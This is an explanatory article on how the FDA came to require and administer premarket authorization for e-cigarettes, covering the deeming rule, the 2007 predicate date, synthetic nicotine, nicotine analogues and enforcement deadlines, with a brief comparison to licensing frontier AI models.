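# FDA Approval of E-Cigarettes and Its Lessons for Approving Frontier AI Models

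## What premarket approval is and how US law came to require it for e-cigarettes

Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a government agency has examined it and given permission. The United States requires this for new medicines and, since 2016, for electronic cigarettes, each of which needs its own authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Few makers have obtained it. In April 2025 shops could lawfully sell 34 e-cigarette products and devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulation of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2025), and thousands more were on sale illegally.

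### The product and the trade-off

An e-cigarette uses a battery to heat a liquid into an aerosol that the user inhales. The liquid usually contains nicotine, flavorings and carrier chemicals such as propylene glycol and glycerol. Nothing burns, so there is no smoke or ash. Closed-pod devices take sealed cartridges that the user replaces when empty. Disposables come filled with liquid, and the user throws away the whole device. Refillable devices have a tank that the user fills from a bottle, and many small firms sell only the bottled liquid. The FDA's legal term, electronic nicotine delivery systems (ENDS), covers devices, liquids and parts, so even a small business can have a great many products. Texas Tobacco Barn, a shop in Lubbock that makes its own liquids, applied to sell more than 2,200 of them, according to *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*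 (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

Nicotine is addictive, but much of the damage from smoking comes from other substances in tobacco and its smoke. Early, limited testing found far lower levels of toxins in some e-cigarettes than in cigarettes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). Smokers who switch completely therefore probably benefit, though the evidence is stronger for the short term than for the long term. In its review of JUUL2, a pod device, the FDA found that 28.4 to 49.3 percent of people using the menthol pod had stopped smoking cigarettes after six weeks, according to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026).

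The same device offers no such gain to a teenager who would never have smoked. It brings a risk of addiction, and nicotine may harm the parts of the adolescent brain that control attention, learning and impulses. By 2015, more US high school students used e-cigarettes than cigarettes. Use among young people has since fallen. Government surveys found that 5.9 percent of middle and high school students had vaped in the previous 30 days in 2024, while 6.5 percent of adults used e-cigarettes in 2023. The two groups' interests conflict most directly over flavors. Studies have found that flavors attract young people, and some have found that they also attract adults trying to give up cigarettes. Banning a fruit flavor to protect young people may therefore keep some adults smoking.

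### Ways to regulate a risky product

Under approval regulation, the law forbids a product or activity until a regulator permits it, and the applicant must show that it should be permitted. *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* requires the FDA to refuse a new tobacco product if there is “a lack of a showing” that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA must therefore refuse a product when the evidence is insufficient, even if it has not proved that the product is harmful.

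Governments have tools other than premarket approval, and US tobacco law contains versions of most of them. One is the product standard, a limit that every maker must meet. Congress wrote two into the law. One bans added flavors other than menthol or tobacco in cigarettes, and the other limits pesticide residue in tobacco. Standards are easy to apply once they exist, but the regulator must first know which feature of the product causes the harm, and agreeing on a limit can take years. The FDA has proposed four more standards since 2017 and completed none, as the Fifth Circuit's *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026) notes.

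Under notification, a lighter requirement, the maker tells the agency about the product and may sell it unless the agency objects. Congress used a similar transitional rule for tobacco products that came on the market between February 2007 and 21 months after the 2009 law. Makers could keep selling these products if they filed a report in time claiming that the product was equivalent to an older one.

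The government can also let companies sell products without prior approval and rely on recalls and lawsuits by injured customers after harm occurs. This works tolerably well when an injury comes quickly and points to one product, as when a battery explodes. Lung cancer appears decades later, in people who may have smoked several brands. That is a good argument for checking nicotine products in advance, but advance checks can also do harm. While an application waits, smokers who would have switched to that product may go on smoking, and their illnesses are much harder to trace to the agency than injuries from a product it approved.

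### From drug law to tobacco law

The FDA first tried to regulate tobacco with a statute meant for medicines. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which dates from 1938, requires the agency to approve new drugs before sale and to refuse any that are not safe and effective. For decades the FDA told Congress that the Act gave it no power over tobacco sold without health claims. In August 1996 it reversed that position, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. On that basis it banned sales to minors, required photo identification for younger buyers, and restricted vending machines and advertising.

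Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion relied on the FDA's own finding that tobacco killed more than 400,000 people a year. She reasoned that no product that dangerous could pass a safety test, so if drug law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them, even though it wanted only modest rules. The Court held that Congress could not have intended a ban, because it had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965 while leaving cigarettes on sale.

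Congress responded with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 (the Tobacco Control Act). It gave the FDA power over the manufacture, sale and advertising of tobacco products, set up a Center for Tobacco Products inside the agency and required authorization for new products. It also replaced the test that had defeated the 1996 rule. The FDA would now ask whether selling a product was “appropriate for the protection of the public health”, counting the effects on users and non-users together. A harmful product could pass if it drew enough people away from something worse. The Act immediately covered cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and it let the FDA “deem” other tobacco products subject to the Act by regulation.

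E-cigarettes were not among the four, and the FDA was already treating them as unapproved drug-device combinations. In April 2009, the agency had refused entry to a shipment belonging to Sottera, an importer that traded as NJOY. NJOY joined another importer's lawsuit. It argued that drug law could not apply after *Brown & Williamson* because it sold its product for “smoking pleasure” and made no medical claims.

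The FDA replied that the 2000 ruling protected only products about which Congress had passed specific statutes, chiefly cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. It also pointed out that in 1987 it had warned the maker of Favor, an early smokeless nicotine inhaler, that it was selling an unapproved drug. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington sided with NJOY. Judge Stephen Williams read the Supreme Court's ruling as barring the FDA from regulating any tobacco product as a drug unless it was sold with therapeutic claims, and he noted that no court had tested the agency's position on Favor. The question was fairly close. Williams conceded that the earlier ruling was “not crystal clear”, and Judge Merrick Garland agreed only with the result.

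After *Sottera*, the FDA could regulate an e-cigarette as a drug only if its maker claimed that it treated something, such as nicotine addiction. The agency could still use its new tobacco powers, which the judges thought would keep the public safe enough, but it first had to issue a rule bringing e-cigarettes under the Act. It did not issue this rule, known as the deeming rule, until May 2016. In the meantime, sales grew rapidly with no federal review of what was in the products.

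### Routes to market

Under the Tobacco Control Act, a product counts as new if it was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, the predicate date, or if its maker has changed it since. Senators introduced an earlier version of the legislation, *S. 625* (2007), on that day. A new product can lawfully reach the market in three ways.

- Premarket tobacco product application (PMTA). The maker submits everything known about the product's health risks, its ingredients, how the factory makes it and how the label will look. The FDA applies the public-health standard and, under the statute, must decide within 180 days.
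- Substantial equivalence. The maker shows that the product has the same characteristics as one on the market on the predicate date, or that the differences raise no new questions of public health.
- Exemption from substantial equivalence. This covers minor changes, such as a different quantity of an additive, to a product that is already lawful.

Products on sale on the predicate date need none of these. The FDA used to call them "grandfathered" and since 2022 has called them "pre-existing", as the FDA's *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products* explains. A cigarette brand sold on that date can therefore stay on the market without premarket review, as long as it is unchanged. Few e-cigarettes were on the US market that early, so their makers had hardly any older products to compare theirs with. In practice, the PMTA, the most demanding of the three, became their only route. This is an awkward result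 for a public-health law, because it let the more dangerous product stay on sale automatically while requiring its probable substitute to get authorization.

Selling a new product without authorization is illegal, and the law classes an unauthorized product as "adulterated" and "misbranded" whatever it contains. The FDA can seek a fine or ask a federal court to stop the sales. It can also delay enforcement, and its choices about when to act have shaped the market as much as its decisions on applications.

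### Rules and individual decisions

A US agency that wants to set a general requirement usually does so by notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a draft, invites the public to comment, answers the comments and issues a final rule that binds everyone. This process is slow and can draw a huge response. The FDA's 1995 proposal on tobacco drew more than 700,000 submissions. An agency can also decide individual cases by order, which is called adjudication. Each order settles one applicant's case, but the agency normally applies the same reasoning to the next, so a general standard can develop without ever being published as a draft. Agencies also issue guidance, which sets out their current thinking but does not have the force of a rule.

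Under the Tobacco Control Act, the FDA must set product standards through rulemaking, but it decides premarket tobacco product applications (PMTAs) through adjudication. Much of the litigation over e-cigarettes concerns the line between the two. The FDA has refused to authorize flavored e-cigarettes unless the applicant shows that they help adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones do. VDX Distro, a maker of menthol liquids, argued that this requirement was in effect a product standard, adopted without the public comment the law requires. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026. It reasoned that a product standard is a fixed rule that no evidence can overcome, such as the ban on strawberry-flavored cigarettes, while a flavored e-cigarette can still be authorized if its maker has the data.

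That is a persuasive reading of the statute, but it does less to answer the practical complaint that applicants had no chance to comment on a test the FDA then applied to one flavored product after another. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that the Act left the FDA free to develop the test case by case, but it declined to decide whether some other legal principle required a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA did eventually issue a general rule about the contents of an application, *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021), more than a year after the deadline for products already on sale.

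### Chronology, 2009 to 2026

- April 2009: The FDA refuses entry to NJOY's e-cigarettes as unapproved drug-device combinations.
- 2009: Congress passes the Tobacco Control Act.
- 7 December 2010: The D.C. Circuit decides *Sottera*.
- 10 May 2016: The FDA publishes the deeming rule, which brings e-cigarettes under the Act.
- 9 September 2020: Applications fall due for e-cigarettes that were on sale on 8 August 2016.
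- 26 August 2021: The FDA refuses about 55,000 flavored products.
- 5 October 2021: The FDA publishes its final rule on premarket applications.
- 12 October 2021: The FDA authorizes e-cigarettes for the first time, three tobacco-flavored products from R.J. Reynolds Vapor Company.
- 15 March 2022: The president signs a law that extends the Act to nicotine from any source, including synthetic nicotine.
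- 21 June 2024: The FDA authorizes menthol e-cigarettes for the first time, four products from NJOY.
- 2025: The Supreme Court largely upholds the FDA's refusals of sweet-flavored liquids.
- 11 March 2026: The FDA issues draft guidance on flavored e-cigarettes and the risk to young people, one of the entries in the FDA's *Guidance Related to Tobacco Products*.
- 5 May 2026: The FDA authorizes four products from Glas, among them the first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, as reported in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026).
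- 12 May 2026: The FDA issues new enforcement priorities that open the way for more unauthorized products. Senior staff in its own tobacco center had not expected them, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).
- 28 August 2026: The FDA authorizes JUUL2 with tobacco and menthol pods.
- September 2026: The FDA promises simpler approval rules. Its backlog has led it to miss the statutory deadline routinely, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

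Proposals to license frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, would also bar release without a regulator's permission. The FDA's experience with e-cigarettes is useful because the agency had to impose approval on an industry that was already selling a great many products to the public, amid disputed evidence about their benefits and harms. An AI regulator could well start from a similar position. Those who draft its statute will also face the problem that decided *Brown & Williamson*. If the law requires proof of safety and no developer can supply it, licensing amounts to a ban, whether or not the legislature intended one.

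## Bringing a new product under the law: the 2016 rule, the 2007 cut-off date and synthetic nicotine

An approval requirement applies only to the products that the law defines. Makers can redesign their products to fall outside a definition that is too narrow, while one that is too broad gives the agency products that do little harm and that it lacks the staff to review. The law also needs a cut-off date, so that only products introduced after it require approval. For tobacco, Congress set both the definition and the date in the 2009 Act, when e-cigarettes were barely on the market.

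### What the deeming rule covered

The FDA proposed the deeming rule on 25 April 2014 and received 135,000 comments, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). It published the final version on 10 May 2016, and the rule took effect on 8 August. Under the 2009 Act, a tobacco product was anything “made or derived from tobacco” and intended for human consumption, along with its components, parts and accessories. E-liquid qualified because its nicotine came from tobacco leaf. The rule extended the Act to everything else that fitted the definition, including cigars, pipe tobacco, hookah tobacco and nicotine gels. It also covered products that nobody had yet invented, and the FDA (2016) gave the example of recreational nicotine that people might absorb through the skin or spray into the nose.

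The FDA regulated e-cigarette hardware that contains no tobacco, such as batteries, by treating it as a “component or part” of a tobacco product. It defined a component or part as any software or assembly of materials “intended or reasonably expected” to affect how a tobacco product works, or to help people consume one. Tanks, heating coils, batteries, liquid vials and a device's software met that definition. The rule excluded accessories such as ashtrays and lighters because the FDA expected them to have little effect on health. A federal court later accepted this reading for empty devices and nicotine-free liquids in *Nicopure v. FDA* (Food and Drug Law Institute [FDLI], 2018).

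Some commenters wanted a separate legal category for "vapor products", which several states already had. The FDA declined, reasoning that a general definition would also cover later inventions. That was sensible in a market where designs changed quickly. But it also meant that a shop bottling its own liquid faced the same requirements as a multinational selling sealed pods, because the FDA counted any shop that mixed liquids for sale as a manufacturer.

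From 8 August 2016, federal law prohibited selling e-cigarettes to anyone under 18, giving out free samples, and selling them from vending machines in places open to minors. Makers had to register their factories and list their ingredients, and they could not advertise a product as less harmful without a modified risk order. A warning that nicotine is addictive became compulsory two years later. Most importantly, new products now needed authorization. The FDA postponed enforcing that requirement for e-cigarettes already on the market, so they stayed on sale even though they were now illegal. It did not postpone enforcement for products launched after 8 August.

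Many commenters objected that e-cigarettes were far less dangerous than cigarettes and that the FDA should show harm before regulating them. Some compared nicotine to caffeine. The FDA answered that no long-term studies had settled whether e-cigarettes helped or hurt public health, and that regulation would help it find out. This is a good argument for ingredient lists and factory registration, which are fairly cheap and produce information. It is a weaker argument for premarket approval, which requires a maker to have the evidence before earning any revenue from the product. But under the Act, the approval requirement applied automatically once the FDA deemed a product to be covered, and the agency could soften it only by delaying enforcement.

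### The flavor provision that the White House removed

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews major FDA rules before they are published, and it had already softened the 2014 proposal. According to Glantz (2014), in *White House significantly weakened FDA's proposed rules for cigars and ecigs*, the FDA had wanted to prohibit “non-face-to-face sales”, which could have led to a ban on online sales, but OMB narrowed the prohibition to vending machines.

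In the draft of the final rule that reached the White House in October 2015, the FDA planned to give existing products time to apply for authorization, but to withhold that grace period from every flavored product except those flavored like tobacco. Menthol counted as a flavor. The FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products*, a copy of the rule with the White House's edits marked, shows that shops would have had 180 days from publication to sell their stock. Flavored e-cigarettes would therefore have had to leave the market by November 2016. Newspapers and campaigners called this a ban, although a maker could return to the market with an authorization. The FDA acknowledged that many products would disappear, at least for a time.

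The FDA supported the measure with 17 pages of evidence, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *White House Missed Opportunity to Protect Kids* (2016). An estimated 1.58 million middle and high school students had used a flavored e-cigarette in one month of 2014. In another survey, 81.5 percent of young people who currently vaped gave the flavors as a reason. OMB deleted the measure and most of the evidence. Its officials had met at least 44 times with industry representatives and about seven times with public health experts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

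Former officials have given two explanations. Cecilia Muñoz, who headed the White House Domestic Policy Council, told the newspaper that the government had hesitated to close vape shops while the science on benefits and harms was unclear. Andrew Perraut, a former OMB analyst, told CSP Daily News, a convenience-store trade publication, that he suspected lawyers had feared a lawsuit. The 2014 proposal had not included the flavor measure, he said, so the public had never had a chance to comment on it. Perraut was not neutral, since he had gone on to represent NJOY in meetings with OMB. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the final rule, in which the FDA maintained that it could set enforcement timetables without public comment. Still, a measure that removed most products from the market in six months would surely have been challenged in court.

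Store sales of Juul, the pod device that became the most popular e-cigarette, rose by more than 640 percent in the year after the rule took effect. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, saw "a direct causal link" between the deletion and the surge in teenage vaping. The deletion probably contributed, because the measure would have removed Juul's sweet and menthol pods just before sales took off. It is impossible to know how many teenagers would have accepted tobacco flavor or bought illegal pods instead, or how many adults would have gone back to cigarettes. Mitch Zeller, then the director of the FDA's tobacco center, said that companies would probably have to address the effect of flavors on young people application by application. The deletion also meant that the FDA later had to decide about flavors for millions of separate products, rather than once in 2016.

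### How the February 2007 date worked

The FDA counts a product as pre-existing only if it was on general sale in the United States on the predicate date itself, 15 February 2007. A product that its maker withdrew in January 2007, or sold only in a test market, does not qualify.

A company can bring a new cigarette to market by arguing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The company can choose any of the many cigarettes that were on sale on the 2007 cut-off date, or a later one that the FDA has already found equivalent to an older product. It does not have to show that selling the new cigarette would protect anyone's health.

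The first step was the hard one for e-cigarette makers. The FDA knew that companies had made some e-cigarettes in 2006 and sold them in the United States in early 2007, and it had identified one device that might have been on sale on the cut-off date. To rely on that device, a maker would have had to prove the date and then account for nine years of design changes. The law also allowed a comparison with an ordinary cigarette, but the FDA warned that a maker might need data on toxic emissions, on how people puffed and how often, and on the product's appeal to young people. This evidence could match or exceed what a PMTA required. Because the test was similarity, even differences that made an e-cigarette safer than a cigarette could count against it.

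That left the full PMTA. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion in *Big Time Vapes v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020) recorded the plaintiffs' estimate that preparing one could cost from about $180,000 to more than $2 million. A large tobacco company could pay that for a few devices, but a small shop could not pay it for hundreds of liquids.

Makers urged the FDA to move the date. Some argued that the agency could do so under its general power to make rules for "efficient enforcement". Others said that Congress had meant the date only for cigarettes and the other original products, and had forgotten to set a later one for the rest. The FDA replied that it could not contradict the plain words of a statute. It pointed out that Congress had carefully separated the provisions for all tobacco products from those for cigarettes alone, and could have written a second date if it had wanted one.

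The FDA also rejected the complaint that the industry had received no warning. It had announced its plan to regulate e-cigarettes in April 2011, and NJOY had itself argued in *Sottera* that its products belonged under the Tobacco Control Act. This was a fair answer to NJOY but a weaker one to the many small shops that had played no part in the case, although anyone who opened a shop after 2011 could have learned of the plan.

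Only Congress could change the date, and some members tried. The Los Angeles Times reported that the text of a bill introduced by Representative Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, came word for word from Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. In 2016 Cole and Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat, proposed the Cole-Bishop amendment, which would have moved the date for newly covered products to the day the deeming rule took effect. The House Appropriations Committee added it to the FDA's funding bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. A separate bill the next year also failed.

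The amendment would have removed an unfair advantage for cigarettes, but it would also have exempted every e-cigarette on sale on 8 August 2016 from premarket review for as long as its maker left it unchanged, whatever its flavor or emissions. Juul, which went on sale in 2015, would have been exempt, and later products could have entered the market by comparison with it. Setting a cut-off date in the future also lets companies rush products into shops before it takes effect. On balance, Congress had good reason to keep the old date, provided that the FDA could review the existing products within a reasonable time. If it could not, the country would have a large illegal market, and cigarettes would be protected from competition.

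### The delegation challenge

Big Time Vapes, a small company that made and sold e-liquids, and a trade association sued the FDA in Mississippi to challenge the deeming power. They argued that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power by letting the agency decide which tobacco products the Act should cover. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The plaintiffs said that the Act contained no such principle because it gave the FDA no guidance on how to choose among cigars, pipe tobacco and e-cigarettes.

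The Fifth Circuit rejected the challenge in June 2020. Smith asked whether Congress had stated a general policy, named the agency responsible and set boundaries on its power. The policy was to protect public health and keep young people from using tobacco. The boundaries came from the definition of a tobacco product, which limited what the FDA could bring under the Act, and from the duties Congress had written into the Act. Smith also noted that the Supreme Court had struck down only two delegations, both in 1935 and both far vaguer. One of them had let the president approve codes of “fair competition” for the whole economy. In 2019 the Court had upheld a similar delegation, in which Congress let the attorney general decide how a new sex offender register applied to people convicted before the law passed.

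The plaintiffs had a point about the lack of criteria, because the Act defines what the FDA may cover but gives little guidance on what it should cover. Existing precedent did not require more, however, and Smith said that a lower court should not guess whether the Supreme Court would tighten the doctrine, even though several justices had shown interest in doing so. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2021), urged the Supreme Court not to hear an appeal, and the Court declined to hear it.

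In 2026 VDX Distro, the menthol liquid maker, invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims extraordinary powers. Judge Cory Wilson found that this was the nondelegation argument restated, and that it had already been rejected in *Big Time Vapes*.

### Synthetic nicotine

The definition that led the deeming power to be upheld in court also limited it to products made or derived from tobacco, and chemists can make nicotine without tobacco. Commenters had raised this problem before the rule was final, asking about nicotine from eggplants or tomatoes. The FDA answered that liquids without any tobacco-derived substance might still be covered as components or parts.

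The FDA took the same position in a court brief in November 2016, this time about liquids with no nicotine at all. Next Generation Labs, a maker of synthetic nicotine, took the brief as confirmation that the rule did not cover its product, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Synthetic nicotine off FDA hook* (2016), but the FDA had not said that. Reason's *The FDA Keeps Us Guessing About the Scope of Its E-Cigarette Regulations* called the agency's statement “hard to decipher”. This criticism was partly fair, since whether a liquid was a component depended on how people were likely to use it. A bottle of synthetic liquid might be used in a device alongside tobacco-derived nicotine. A sealed disposable filled only with synthetic nicotine had a much stronger case for exemption, because there was no tobacco product for it to be part of.

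For several years tobacco-derived nicotine was cheaper than synthetic nicotine, so companies had little reason to switch. That changed after the September 2020 application deadline passed and the FDA began refusing flavored products. Puff Bar, a brand of flavored disposables that the FDA had told to leave the market in 2020, came back in 2021 with what it called tobacco-free nicotine. In that year's government survey, it was the brand young people used most. Vaping360, a vaping news site, reported that some smaller companies that had registered liquids with tobacco-derived nicotine also switched to synthetic. Users noticed little difference, because the molecule is the same.

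The FDA had one other possible power over synthetic nicotine: drug law, which covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The rulings in *Brown & Williamson* and *Sottera* had protected only tobacco products from drug law, so a company that insisted its nicotine did not come from tobacco was arguably giving up that protection. But the FDA would have had to prove what each maker intended, probably in a long series of lawsuits, and Congress acted first.

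On 15 March 2022 the president signed a spending law that widened the definition of “tobacco product” to include products “containing nicotine from any source”. The law brought these products under the Act directly, without another deeming rule. It also automatically changed the wording of existing FDA regulations, and the agency only had to update the printed text a year later, as the Federal Register's *Statutory Amendments to the Definition of the Term “Tobacco Product”* (2023) records. This process was far quicker than the deeming rule, which came seven years after the 2009 Act.

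The new definition took effect on 14 April 2022. Makers had until 14 May to apply for authorization, and from 13 July they could not lawfully sell a synthetic nicotine product without authorization, even if the FDA had not finished reviewing their application. Makers had 60 days after the law was signed to prepare applications that normally require studies of health effects and consumer behavior.

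More than 200 companies submitted nearly one million applications by the May deadline, according to the FDA (2022). Most failed the first check, in which staff see whether an application contains the required parts. The FDA refused to accept applications for more than 926,000 products and accepted just over 9,500 applications, mostly for e-cigarettes and e-liquids, according to its *Regulation and Enforcement of Non-Tobacco Nicotine (NTN) Products*, which gives figures up to October 2023. The agency had not authorized any synthetic nicotine products by then.

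These numbers are poor evidence about safety, since the FDA's scientists never assessed most of the products. They mainly reflect that filing was cheap and that companies listed everything they might want to sell. By October 2022 the FDA had sent more than 60 warning letters to makers of synthetic nicotine products. The trade advocate Gregory Conley complained to Vaping360 that the agency was going after the “lowest of low-hanging fruit”, small American companies that had registered with it in the past. The criticism is partly fair, because registration gives the FDA an address to write to, which it lacks for anonymous importers.

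### Nicotine analogues

The 2022 amendment covers nicotine from any source, but only nicotine, which the Act defines as the molecule C₁₀H₁₄N₂ and its salts and complexes. Chemists can add a few atoms to make a different molecule that acts similarly on the body. The best-known example is 6-methylnicotine, which has one extra carbon atom and two extra hydrogen atoms. Companies have sold it in flavored disposables that look like any other e-cigarette and have told customers that these products do not need FDA authorization.

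Read literally, the statute supports sellers who say that nicotine analogues are not tobacco products, at least where the liquid contains no nicotine and nothing else from tobacco. The Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (August 2026) quoted the definition, which still had its 2022 wording and did not mention analogues. The FDA cannot fix this with another deeming rule, because such a rule can cover only products that already meet the definition. It could argue that a refillable device or a bottle of analogue liquid is a component of a tobacco product if people are likely to use it with nicotine. It could also turn to drug law, as it did with synthetic nicotine. Its case would be somewhat stronger here, because a seller who says that the product is not a tobacco product cannot easily claim the protection that courts gave to tobacco products. Until a court rules or Congress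 amends the statute, the law remains uncertain, and users are inhaling substances with a much shorter safety record than nicotine.

### Defining a product by source, function or effect

Legislators can define a product by the source of its active ingredient, as Congress did in 2009. Such a definition is easy to apply, because a supplier's records or a laboratory test can often identify the source, but it is also easy to avoid once another source becomes affordable. The source of nicotine does not affect a teenager's risk of addiction, so a maker that switched to synthetic nicotine avoided regulation without making its product safer.

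A definition by function covers whatever people use for a certain purpose. The FDA's test for components works this way, which is why an empty tank counts as a tobacco product. A company can try to escape the test by selling the pieces of a product separately, each for some innocent use. For example, it might sell flavored liquid without nicotine and leave customers to buy the nicotine elsewhere. The words "reasonably expected" in the test let the FDA consider what customers actually do and ignore an implausible label. The drawback is uncertainty, since sellers of nicotine-free liquid could not easily tell in 2016 whether the rule applied to them.

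Defining a product by its effect would deal best with nicotine analogues. A statute could cover any substance that people inhale for recreation and that acts on the same brain receptors as nicotine. A maker could still alter the molecule again and publish no research on its effects, leaving the agency to run the tests while sales continued. Requiring the maker to prove that its substance lacks the effect would reduce that problem. A definition is also weaker if it depends on the effect the seller *intends*, as drug law does. After *Sottera*, e-cigarette companies could stay outside drug law by avoiding medical claims.

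A broader definition needs more exceptions. A law covering everything that acts like nicotine would have to exempt medicines that help people stop smoking, some of which act on the same receptors. Even in the 2022 amendment, Congress had to state that food is not a tobacco product, because tomatoes and eggplants contain traces of natural nicotine.

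## Deciding what may stay on sale while applications are pending

When the deeming rule took effect on 8 August 2016, it made about 25,000 new tobacco products already on sale illegal, including e-cigarettes, cigars and hookah tobacco. The figure comes from *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland that shortened the time these products could stay on the market. An agency in this position can order everything off the market until it finishes its reviews, but that removes useful products along with harmful ones, and some people who relied on the useful ones will go back to cigarettes. Or it can let illegal sales continue while it reviews the applications, and risk the temporary arrangement becoming permanent.

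Congress gave recently launched cigarettes a grace period in 2009, but it provided none for products that the FDA began regulating later. For those, the FDA used enforcement discretion, announcing that it would not act against certain products even though selling them remained illegal. The agency can reverse this policy at any time, and state officials can still act under their own laws.

### The first deadlines and the 2017 postponement

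In the deeming rule, the FDA allowed more time for harder applications. Makers of products already on sale had 12 months to request an exemption from substantial equivalence, 18 months to file a substantial equivalence report and 24 months to file a PMTA. Products with a pending application could then stay on sale for another 12 months while the FDA reviewed it. An e-cigarette could stay on sale until August 2018 without an application and until August 2019 with one. After that, the FDA could act against it even if the review was unfinished.

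The FDA set an end date because it had concluded that letting products stay on sale indefinitely without authorization could put young people at risk of tobacco-related disease. Health groups accepted a limited grace period. Those that later sued had agreed, in their comments on the draft rule, that the FDA had some freedom to adapt the statute to products newly brought under it.

The FDA moved the PMTA deadline twice in 2017. In May it added three months, to 8 November 2018. In August, under Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, it postponed the deadline to 2022 for e-cigarettes and to 2021 for cigars and other products that burn. It also dropped the 12-month limit, so a product could stay on sale after its maker applied until the FDA reached a decision. The agency did not invite public comment before these changes.

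The FDA planned to use the extra years to write rules on the contents of applications, develop product standards and publish guidance. This was a reasonable argument for postponing the deadline, since makers in 2017 would have been paying for studies without knowing exactly what the agency wanted. It did not justify dropping the limit on review time, the only part of the policy that put pressure on the FDA itself. The FDA did not issue the rules on contents until October 2021, and it still had not finished the product standards in mid-2026.

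### The Maryland rulings

The American Academy of Pediatrics, other health organizations and five doctors sued the FDA in federal court in Maryland in 2018. They argued that the August 2017 policy contradicted the Tobacco Control Act, that the FDA should have used notice-and-comment rulemaking, and that it had not given adequate reasons. The FDA replied that the policy had not legally harmed the plaintiffs, that courts could not review how it used its enforcement discretion, and that a policy statement did not need public comment.

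In October 2018, while the case was pending, Gottlieb and Alex Azar, the health secretary, wrote in the Washington Post that teenage vaping had become an epidemic and that the FDA was reconsidering the 2022 deadline. In March 2019 the agency published a draft policy that would have ended its tolerance of most flavored e-cigarettes. Judge Paul Grimm first set the lawsuit aside to let the FDA finish, but he reconsidered at the plaintiffs' request. He wrote that the FDA's promise to act "as quickly as possible" should be taken "with a grain of salt" given its record, noting that it had taken no final action on any PMTA since June 2017.

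Grimm ruled for the plaintiffs on 15 May 2019. He accepted that the policy had harmed the groups by depriving them of information they needed. When the FDA authorizes a product, it publishes its findings on the product's contents and health effects, which the groups use in their work with doctors and parents. Without reviews, they had to do the research themselves. The Academy said it had spent about 2,000 hours on e-cigarettes since the policy came out.

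The harder question was whether a court could review the policy. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, judges generally let an agency decide when not to enforce a law. The Court allowed for an exception where an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its duties. *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit* (Dickos, 2026) explains that Grimm found the FDA had done this. By letting unreviewed products stay on sale for five years or more, the agency had in effect replaced premarket review with review after the fact. Grimm also held that a change of this size required notice and comment.

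In July 2019 Judge Grimm gave makers ten months, until May 2020, to apply, and let their products stay on sale in the meantime. Once a maker had applied, its product could stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed the application. In April 2020 he moved the deadline to 9 September because of the pandemic. His schedule was similar to the FDA's own 2016 plan, which also set a fixed date for applications and a fixed period for reviews.

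| Source of the deadline | PMTA due | How long a product could stay after its maker applied |
|---|---|---|
| Deeming rule, May 2016 | 8 August 2018 | 12 months after the deadline |
| FDA extension, May 2017 | 8 November 2018 | 12 months after the deadline |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Court order, July 2019 | May 2020 | Up to one year from application |
| Court order, April 2020 | 9 September 2020 | Up to one year from application |
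| Synthetic nicotine law, March 2022 | 14 May 2022 | Until 13 July 2022 |

Several of the groups that won the case now blame the 2017 postponement for part of the rise in teenage vaping. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the policy contributed to the epidemic, and quotes Gottlieb's 2019 description of an “epidemic-level rise”. The timing only partly supports this, because the sharpest increase came between 2017 and 2018, when e-cigarettes already on the market could have stayed there under the original timetable too. The postponement may have encouraged companies to invest and advertise, because they expected years of undisturbed sales, but it did not directly affect what shops could stock until November 2018.

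### The 2020 enforcement priorities

The FDA's draft of March 2019 drew more than 15,000 comments, and the agency answered them in a 52-page guidance document, which it revised in April 2020. It would now give priority to enforcement against three groups of e-cigarettes:

- cartridge-based products in any flavor except tobacco and menthol
- any product whose maker did not take adequate steps to keep it from minors
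- any product that its maker aimed at minors or marketed in a way likely to attract them

In March 2019 the FDA had planned to spare mint as well, but the final policy did not.

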